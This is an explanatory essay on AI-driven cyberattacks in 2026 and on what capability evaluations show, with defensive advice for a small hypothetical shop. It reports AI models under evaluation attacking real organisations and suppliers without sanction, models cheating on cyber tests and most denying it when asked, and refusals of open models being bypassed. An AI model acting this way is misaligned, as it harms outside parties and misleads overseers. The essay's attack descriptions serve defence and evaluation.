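The distinction still matters because cheap labour weakens friction more than it weakens hard barriers. Suppose getting past friction takes a specialist three weeks, at a total cost of $15,000, while passing a hard barrier takes one more flaw that costs $200,000 to find. If a model does the tedious work for $100, the cost of getting past friction falls by more than 99 per cent. If the same model makes finding flaws ten times cheaper, passing the hard barrier still costs $20,000. The defender can also raise that cost again by finding and removing the flaws that would defeat the barrier, but this does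 not restore friction.

Compilers can add a standard check that stops a program when this kind of memory error occurs, but the flawed FreeBSD function didn't have it. The setting in use added the check only to functions that handle certain types of data, and this function handled another type. FreeBSD also loads its kernel at the same place in memory every time, so the attacker didn't need a second flaw to locate the kernel.

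The remaining obstacle was a number the attacker had to supply, one of about 4.3 billion possibilities. Trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 50 days, but Mythos Preview discovered that the server would give an unauthenticated user enough information to reduce this to a few guesses. The number could only slow an attacker down, and the model got past it with a shortcut rather than by trying every possibility. Someone reading FreeBSD's documentation might have counted several layers of protection where this piece of code had almost none. A defender can find such gaps by having a model attack a private copy of the system, just as an attacker would to rehearse.

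Linux's resistance to attack over a network protects Marlow only as long as no other program on the server lets an attacker in. An exploit for the shop program would give an attacker much the same access as an ordinary user, which was the starting point for the model's chains. The attackers who took over the 24 firewalls in October combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw in this way. A sandbox that limits the requests the shop program can make to the kernel would leave an attacker fewer flaws to use.

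### Ways round the layers

An attacker with a valid password may not have to exploit anything. @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡* describes break-ins, investigated by Google and Mandiant, in which attackers used ARTEX. They got in by old methods, using stolen credentials and unpatched flaws. The agents then looked for useful permissions, tried several routes and corrected their own mistakes. In one campaign against American and European companies, they usually took about four hours to get from the first stolen account to deep access, and 15 minutes in the fastest case.

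Some of these attacks failed because the stolen account lacked the necessary permissions, or because security software stopped the agents from moving to other machines. Narrow permissions can stop an AI attacker as they can a human one, though the published cases don't show how often. Lahousse (2026), in *AI agenten bij Vlaamse gemeenten en het DIVD*, judges that attackers have become faster and cheaper, but not cleverer.

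A second login check is the usual defence against stolen passwords. 444's *Egy amatőr hacker 1,2 millió belga lakos adatait lopta el AI segítségével* (2026) describes an amateur who used an AI agent to steal data on 1.2 million residents of 82 Flemish municipalities in November. He also attacked more than 50 other organisations, including banks and insurers. Investigators say the organisations that kept him out had a second login check, limits on which addresses could connect, and checks on the server itself. Organisations that take these precautions probably protect themselves well in other ways too, so the second login check may not be the only reason he failed.

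The check itself can also be flawed. IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* reports security consultant David Kennedy's account of an attack on one of his customers. He said more than 30 kinds of AI agent used valid passwords, got past the second check through an error in the company's application, stole data and encrypted the whole file system, all in 14 minutes. Kennedy didn't name the customer, and nobody has confirmed the story.

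Criminals often get passwords by deceiving staff. Kennedy says that less skilled groups collect passwords with fake messages and sell them to more capable groups. An intruder already inside a company's system can make such messages more convincing. In one case Google investigated, ARTEX used a company's own notification system to send a test email to more than 1,300 employees. A sandbox around the photograph software would not stop Marlow's employee from believing a message that came from Marlow's own system.

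**Suppliers** give attackers another way in. The attacker who obtained the Flemish municipalities' data didn't need to attack their own systems, because he broke into the badly protected server of a company that worked for them. The company hadn't encrypted the files or kept its customers' data apart, so one break-in exposed the data of all 82 customers.

Barracuda, which sells security products, gave a supplier of AI services a key to its cloud accounts for a project and never cancelled it. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI-hacktool Artex kraakt bedrijfsnetwerk binnen 3 uur, waarschuwt FBI* reports that attackers broke into the supplier in October and first used the key on 1 November. Within a day they had reached source code and the servers that run Barracuda's services. An employee noticed something odd on 4 November, after the attack had ended. Barracuda's records were too sparse to show what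 the attackers had seen, so it replaced every key they could have reached.

A break-in at one supplier can expose thousands of customers. In its warning about ARTEX on 13 November, the FBI described a break-in at ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that stores copies of companies' data. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) mentions attempted logins to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but Welingelichte Kringen reports that the attackers gained access to them.

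**Hardware** lies underneath most of the layers. A device's *firmware*, the built-in software that starts it and controls its parts, runs before the operating system can protect anything. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview found firmware flaws that gave them full control of smartphones, and that it also found a way past a phone's lock screen. They had published no details by April, because no fixes were available. Marlow rents its server and can't inspect the hardware, so it has to trust the hosting company and the machine's makers.

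### Nineteen minutes and nineteen hours

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is a mostly volunteer group that finds security flaws and warns the people affected. On 21 September 2026 an AI agent broke into DIVD's helpdesk system, Zammad. The agent used two zero-days, one to run its own code on the server and one to take full control. Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026) quotes DIVD as saying this took seconds.

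DIVD couldn't have installed a fix, because none existed. It might have escaped by luck if it had been running version 7 of Zammad, which the first flaw doesn't work against. The agent also exploited people's ordinary working habits. Logging out promptly would not have helped, because according to WATTBA's *AI-agent kaapte binnen 1,3 seconde een beheerderssessie bij DIVD* (2026), the agent took over an administrator's session 1.3 seconds after the administrator logged in.

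The attack was easy to notice. DIVD called it "loud and very very messy", and found that the agent had spoiled one of its own attacks by guessing passwords at the same time. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports an analysis by the security company Symantec, based on DIVD's own assessment. DIVD detected the attack after 19 minutes, but its response didn't begin for 19 hours, and containing the intruder took another nine. (Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* says DIVD noticed suspicious activity on 24 September, but this may be a confusion with the date of its first public statement.)

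| Case | What the attacker did | When the defender noticed |
|---|---|---|
| DIVD | Took full control of one server within seconds | After 19 minutes; the response began 19 hours later |
| Barracuda | Went from one key to the company's main servers within a day | After three days |
| Kennedy's customer | Stole data and encrypted all files in 14 minutes | After about four and a half hours |

During those hours, DIVD depended on protections that needed no human attention. DIVD says the separation of its networks and the work of its staff, once they responded, kept the intruder from going deeper. The agent still copied volunteers' email addresses and possibly other contact details, which could help someone impersonate the volunteers.

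In the earlier formula, an alarm raises d, the chance that a failure ends the attack, only if someone acts on it in time. In the ARTEX campaign whose attacks took four hours on average, a response within an hour would have interrupted a typical attack but not the fastest one. For attacks that take minutes, the first step has to be automatic, such as cutting the server off from the network when the signs of an attack are strong enough.

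Suppose false alarms cause an automatic cut-off to take Marlow's shop offline once a month, at a cost of $300 each time, or $3,600 a year. If a serious break-in would cost the shop $200,000, the cut-off pays for itself when it lowers the yearly chance of one by more than 1.8 percentage points.

AI can also help the defender tell real alarms from false ones. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that language models sorting the company's security alerts first exposed the attack. The company then had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the intruders had done, and finished in hours. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't show how many real attacks the same system has missed.

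The agents of 2026 leave a lot of evidence. Google recorded ARTEX making 27 requests about permissions in 23 seconds, which no person would do by hand. But Google expects such traces to fade as the tools improve. Amazon executives warn in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) that attackers can already blend in even when their tools leave recognisable marks.

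### Decoys for AI agents

A defender can also try to waste the attacker's effort. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, studied 300 searches for flaws by an AI agent and found that the agent spent about 74 per cent of its time checking the flaws it suspected. Checking took 11 times as long per suspected flaw as forming the suspicion. On average, the agent suspected 32 flaws in a run, began to check 24 and gave up on 63 per cent of those checks.

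The RedHerring system adds harmless code that looks like a flaw. Each decoy imitates a real flaw from the public record, but its dangerous step would run only under a condition that no input can meet. The defender can easily prove that the condition is impossible to meet, while an attacker would have to solve a very hard mathematical problem to be sure.

In a toy version, the dangerous step runs only if the square of the input leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 21. No whole number has such a square. Anyone who knows that 21 is 3 × 7 can prove this quickly, because a number that leaves 5 when divided by 21 leaves 2 when divided by 3, and a square divided by 3 leaves only 0 or 1. An attacker could also try all 21 remainders. RedHerring replaces 21 with the product of two enormous secret primes, which leaves too many remainders to try, and nobody knows an efficient way to recover the primes.

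Zhang and colleagues tested this on 33 open-source projects with five models, giving each model the same budget with and without decoys. With decoys, the models found 38.7 to 60.4 per cent fewer real flaws and spent 30.6 to 51.5 per cent of their output on the decoys. An agent warned that decoys might be present still found 37.2 per cent fewer flaws than an agent given the same warning about code without decoys. The decoys slowed the programs by less than 1 per cent.

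The fixed budget matters most in judging these results. Every real flaw is still in the program, and an attacker can pay for a longer search. If finds rise in proportion to spending, an attacker needs 1.6 to 2.5 times the budget to find as many flaws as without the decoys. So although each decoy contains a hard barrier, the defence as a whole only adds friction. Finds usually become rarer as a search goes on, so the budget needed may be higher still, but a patient attacker can pay for the extra searching.

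The experiment also counted a flaw only if the agent produced an input that crashed the program, so it provides little evidence about logic errors, which caused several of the worst cases of 2026, including wp2shell. The agents worked from source code and started without knowledge of earlier searches. A group of attackers could share a list of known decoys, or compare the program with a version from before the decoys were added. The maker would then have to keep producing new decoys.

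Decoys also waste honest people's time. If curl's code were full of decoys, the outsiders who search it with AI would find fewer real flaws and might report some false ones. RedHerring suits a company that can search its own code thoroughly, knows which parts are decoys, and doesn't need outside help.

### What Marlow should do first

Marlow has one employee and a small budget, so it should first close the entrances that attackers can use without an exploit. The employee can require a second login check for every administrator, cancel keys that former suppliers still hold, and block access to the administrator's page from the internet. These steps cost little, and their absence helped attackers in several of the cases above. According to TechCrunch, as cited by Welingelichte Kringen, the South Korean banks that lost customers' data to ARTEX this year had no second login check.

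Marlow should next set limits that work while the employee is asleep. The shop program should have access only to the data it needs, and the web server should not be able to reach the office computers. Marlow should also ask whether its suppliers set similar limits and keep each customer's data separate. It can test its own limits by trying to break them on a copy of the server, which would also reveal protections that are nominally in place but have no effect, as on FreeBSD.

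If money is left, Marlow may have to choose between another layer and a better alarm. Against an attacker who starts again after each failure, either adding a fifth layer that stops nine attempts in ten or raising d from 1 to 10 per cent would cut the chance of eventual success from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Against an attacker who keeps every gain, the better alarm helps far more than the extra layer.

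| Marlow's choice | Chance of success for an attacker who keeps every gain |
|---|---|
| Four layers, 1% chance that a failure ends the attack | 71% |
| Five layers, same alarm | 65% |
| Four layers, 10% chance that a failure ends the attack | 8% |

The better alarm must come with the authority to act on it. Tim Burke, who runs a company that manages other firms' computers, told Infosecurity Magazine that organisations should decide beforehand who may isolate a system or disable an account. At Marlow, the hosting company or an automatic rule must be authorised to do this whenever the employee is away.

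Symantec's Dick O'Brien concludes more broadly that organisations "can't patch their way out of AI" and should measure how fast they can limit an attack instead of how fast they patch. His company sells products for limiting attacks. The zero-days used against DIVD support his point, but the attacker in Flanders used known flaws in old software, and the server in the Dutch laboratory test was out of date. Automatic updates would take up almost none of Marlow's working time, so it has no reason to give them up in favour of the other measures.

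Finally, Marlow needs a backup that no account on the server can change, and the employee should practise restoring the shop from it. Kennedy's customer lost its whole file system in less time than DIVD took to notice an intruder. A tested backup would let the shop sell tiles again within days. It would not help customers whose addresses a thief had already copied, so Marlow should also store fewer customer addresses.

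## What tests of AI cyber capability show

How strong Marlow's limits and alarms need to be depends on what attackers' models can do. AI companies and governments try to measure this with *capability evaluations*, which here means tests of how well a model finds flaws or attacks simulated networks. Every test leaves out part of a real intrusion, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which part.

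### Five kinds of test

| Test | What the model starts with | What a pass shows | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | A small target with a weakness that the testers put there | It can find and use a weakness of a familiar kind | Further layers, staying unnoticed |
| Known flaw | A real program with a flaw that is already public | It can find an error in real code | Making the flaw usable, and everything after that |
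| Exploit writing | A known flaw | It can turn a flaw into control of a program | Finding the flaw, reaching a victim, staying unnoticed |
| Cyber range | A simulated network, usually with a foothold inside it | It can carry an attack through many steps | Getting in, and usually anyone who fights back |
| Search of real software | A program that people use now | It can find zero-days | The victim's own network and staff |

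The puzzles are called *capture-the-flag* challenges because the model must retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Testers might copy Marlow's login page, add one mistake and put the flag behind it. Unlike a real attacker, the model can rely on there being a way in. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses challenges at several levels of difficulty. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time.

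Tests on known flaws use real code, but a model may have seen that code, or the fix, in training. Irregular, an AI security firm, checked for this when it tested whether GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could find flaws in open-source programs. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. The test's rules allowed this, but such successes are weaker evidence that the model could find a flaw in a program it had never seen.

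*ExploitBench* (2026), an exploit-writing test, treats building an exploit as "an entirely separate skill" from triggering a flaw. Anthropic's Firefox experiment also tested exploit writing. *ExploitGym* (2026), another such test, includes common protections that a real exploit would have to overcome.

Searching real software gives the best evidence of whether a model can find zero-days, because the flaws aren't known beforehand. This also means that nobody can count the ones the model missed. Defenders can run such searches on their own systems. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, for example, describes how the institute's engineers had models look for configuration errors in its own research platform.

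### Thirty-two steps without a defender

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million *tokens*, the pieces of text that models read and write.

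| Model | Date of report (2026) | Attempts finished | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | No figure in the text |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | No figure in the text |

The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In an earlier report, GPT-5.5 finished two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

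Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score this closely. A model that finishes 45 per cent of its attempts in the long run has about a 27 per cent chance of finishing three or fewer out of ten, and about a 26 per cent chance of six or more. The two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be closer than their scores suggest. Results on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, are further evidence that the newer version was better. The range simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and no model had finished it before the newer version did so in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers.

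Neither range had any defenders. AISI says they also lacked defensive tools, and that models were not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The models therefore did not have to stay unnoticed, the fifth of an attacker's six tasks. They also did not have to do the first, reaching the system, because they were given access. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once it had been given network access. AISI would not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

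### A network built to resist

AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the hardest, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, helped review the range's design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, protects its internal traffic, and runs security software that responds to attacks automatically. The testers didn't plant a route through the network for attackers to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

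| OpenAI model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs. Twelve successes in a row don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a 78 per cent success rate would achieve them about one time in 20. The cost is below the $1,000 that RAND allows for an amateur's operation, but it excludes the salaries of the people who set up the test.

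Zero Energy is closer to a real company than The Last Ones is, but it had no security team, and no person or AI system responded to the attack. AISI had to turn off a Windows feature that helps protect login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software lacked recent patches. A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. AISI calls this "assumed compromise", and plans to test models from both inside and outside the network in the next version.

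DIVD's staff took 19 hours to start responding to the attack on their helpdesk, which would have been too late to stop GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a team that noticed the attack early and cut off the network within an hour could have interrupted every run. The models might have worked faster or more quietly if they had expected a response.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, separately from finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent on evasion, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On finding and exploiting flaws, Astra scored 100 per cent and Sol 85 per cent. If these scores carry over to real networks, Astra is hardly better than Sol at evasion, the skill that matters most against an alert defender.

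Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and isn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. Many of those networks are less secure than Zero Energy, but they are also larger and messier, and most rely on cloud services that the range didn't include, so the result can't show what share of them the models could break into.

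### How fast the scores rise

AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of small, self-contained tasks. It then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this *time horizon* was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. If a horizon h doubles every d months, its length after t months is

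h × 2^(t/d)

A line of models that starts at 16-minute tasks would reach tasks of about 45 minutes after a year on the older estimate of the doubling time, and about 94 minutes on the newer one. Reaching eight hours would take about five doublings, or nearly two years at the faster rate. Yet Mythos Preview, announced about half a year after Sonnet 4.5, solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the acceleration, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its time at these tasks.

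AISI says it is unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 mark a new, faster trend or a single jump. It gives several other reasons for caution:

- Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. For most of the set it relies on experts' estimates of how long the work would take.
- The longest task takes 12 hours, so the set can't measure a horizon much beyond that.
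- The estimate depends on a small number of models. Leaving out any one of them changes the doubling time from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0.
- Each attempt may use only 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the allowance on a range. Without this cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon at all.

The tasks measure skills in isolation, on machines that nobody is defending, so a doubled horizon doesn't mean that twice as many companies are open to attack. A model with a two-hour horizon might break into nearly all of a set of ordinary companies, while one with a two-day horizon might still fail against the rest. Data from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The similarity between this figure and the cyber doubling time suggests that the cyber trend follows from general progress in programming, which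 is how Anthropic explained Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits.

### An open model on ExploitBench

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a model whose weights (its learned numbers) Z.ai lets anyone download. They warned on 29 September 2026, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models comparable to Mythos Preview had become available outside the companies that restrict access to them.

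One of their tests was ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14 per cent). With this many attempts, chance alone would often produce a difference of about ten successes, so a difference of six doesn't show which model is better. As in the Firefox experiment, a few easy flaws may account for most of the successes.

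On another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while its predecessor GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned two known flaws into a working Chrome exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. The $20.40, like Kues's $25, is the cost of one success.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it benefits if people think open ones are dangerous, but Z.ai also ranked its own model highly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on ExploitBench. Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities, which may be why it did better on CyberGym.

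The gap is larger for long attacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Similarly, the downloadable models that Hacktron tried couldn't adapt the PHP2Shell exploit to new servers. So GLM-5.3 may be nearly as good as Mythos Preview at writing a browser exploit but well behind the best closed models at getting through a company's network.

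### After the weights are public

A company that keeps its model's weights private can watch how customers use the model, block dangerous requests, close accounts and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it loses these controls over the copies people have downloaded. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but users can often undo that training. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. They say these methods failed against Anthropic's protected models.

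Z.ai delayed the release of the weights by two weeks for safety tests, which is less time than Marlow's software maker might need to prepare and test a large set of repairs. Defenders depend much more on the *lag*, the time before an open model can do what the best closed models already do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

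| Open model | Test | Closed model it resembled | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Small tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Small tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Weaker than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The last row falls outside AISI's headline range. AISI gives less weight to results from its cyber ranges because it has only a few of them, and because it can't tell whether a model that stops halfway lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan.

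In July AISI said it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 came out in August, about four months after Mythos Preview, and NIST estimates that it is about four months behind the leading American systems. The head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders was therefore too short to finish most of the open-source repairs, which were still incomplete in November. Haigh expects open models to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

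Open models also help defenders. A software maker that won't send its code to an outside company can search it for vulnerabilities with a model on its own computers, and the search may cost less. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a range costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, the cheapest model got least far on The Last Ones, so it may not be the cheapest per success.

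### Tests that reached real organisations

In several tests in 2026, models attacked organisations that weren't part of the test. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were OpenAI models undergoing a cyber evaluation. AISI says that its comparison of an existing range with a new one, which covered seven models and 122 runs, included "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI later investigated why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted an attack through a supplier.

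The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that skills shown on a simulated network can work on a real one. The people running the test hadn't weakened the company's systems or planted a way in. The company also had its own defences, which exposed the attack. A simulated network with no defenders could not have shown that the agents would get in or that someone would notice.

These cases can't be used to calculate a success rate, because successful attacks on outsiders are more likely to come to light than failed ones, and nobody has published the number of real systems that the agents tried and failed to enter. The 122 runs in AISI's exercise include those in which the model behaved as intended.

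They also expose a weakness in how testers score models, since a score usually records whether the model reached its goal, not what else it did on the way. AISI has since found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attempts unauthorised attacks through suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An organisation that wants to use such a model for defence needs to know this, because an agent looking for flaws in Marlow's shop program might also attack the company that wrote it.

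AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. This protects outsiders but removes resources a real attacker would have, such as online documentation, ready-made tools and exploits for sale. The results may therefore underestimate what the model could do outside the test.

### Errors in both directions

Missing defenders probably make the range results look more alarming than they should. As a rough correction, assume that a good security team would have stopped nine of every ten attempts on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate would fall from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent, and the expected cost of a success would rise from $168 to

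$168 ÷ 0.1 = $1,680

That would still be cheap for an attacker who can try many companies. Attacking a single company would cost more, because a team that stops one attempt can also close the way in. The correction also leaves out the cost of getting a foothold, because the test began with one already in place.

Models sometimes pass a test by breaking its rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models AISI examined for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. If a model gets the flag from the scoring system instead of the target, its score overstates its ability to attack the target, although it has still shown some skill at getting around a barrier.

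The choice of target can also inflate a score. Testers make sure that a puzzle or an ordinary cyber range can be solved, whereas a real system may have no weakness that the attacker is able to exploit. Zero Energy avoids part of this problem because nobody deliberately built an attack route into it.

Small token budgets can make tests understate what a model can do. A model that needs 4 million tokens for a task fails under a limit of 2.5 million, but a thief would pay for the extra tokens. On the test The Last Ones, AISI found that recent models would probably get further with more than 100 million tokens. Better tools or a person steering the model could also raise the scores. AISI didn't measure how much Zero Energy's models could help a human attacker.

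Refusals can also hide ability. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but a few more attempts got past the refusals. AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so those results are a better guide to a stolen or unrestricted model than to the version ordinary customers use.

A test that is too easy can make two unequal models look the same. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so those tasks couldn't have revealed a large difference between them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber tests. Anthropic says that no public exploit test was hard enough for Mythos Preview when the company announced it. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared within about a month and were hard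 enough to leave room for higher scores. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview still failed in 86 per cent of its attempts.

For a company like Marlow, the errors that understate the danger probably matter more. The test included no security team, but Marlow doesn't have one either, and its network is no harder to attack than The Last Ones. A bank with staff on watch all night has better reason to think the range results exaggerate its risk.

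### High and Critical

OpenAI uses test results to decide what protections a model needs. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous cyber capability. Each level has two conditions, and a model reaches the level if it meets either one.

| Level | First condition | Second condition | When OpenAI requires safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | It automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | It automates finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real operations | Before release |
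| Critical | It builds working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened, critical systems, without human help | It plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal | During development as well as before release |

A model can be rated High without defeating a hardened target, because the second condition doesn't require it. Both routes to Critical require success against hardened targets, and the first requires it against many real systems. Neither a high score on puzzles nor completing The Last Ones would be enough for Critical.

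In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical, a decision that outside evidence partly supports. Irregular found that the model could consistently identify and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets and could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but that it didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI's results, published on 1 December, come closer to meeting the second condition. Given only a goal, the models devised new techniques to reach it on a network with strong protections.

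Irregular's and AISI's findings may both be right, because "hardened" can mean different things. Zero Energy had good configuration and automatic security software, but it had no staff to respond, and a flaw in its set-up helped the models. A fully hardened system in RAND's sense might also have several independent layers and people trained to defend them. A developer that waited for a model to beat such a system before treating the model as Critical would already have built it without the safeguards that level requires. OpenAI therefore has reason to act on weaker evidence, even if it sometimes restricts a model that is less dangerous than it seems.

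Based on these results, the NCSC advises organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to take old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them. OpenAI's classification in September changed less for Marlow than AISI's report in April did, because a tile shop isn't a hardened target, and Mythos Preview had already got through a small, weakly defended network before any model reached the Critical level.
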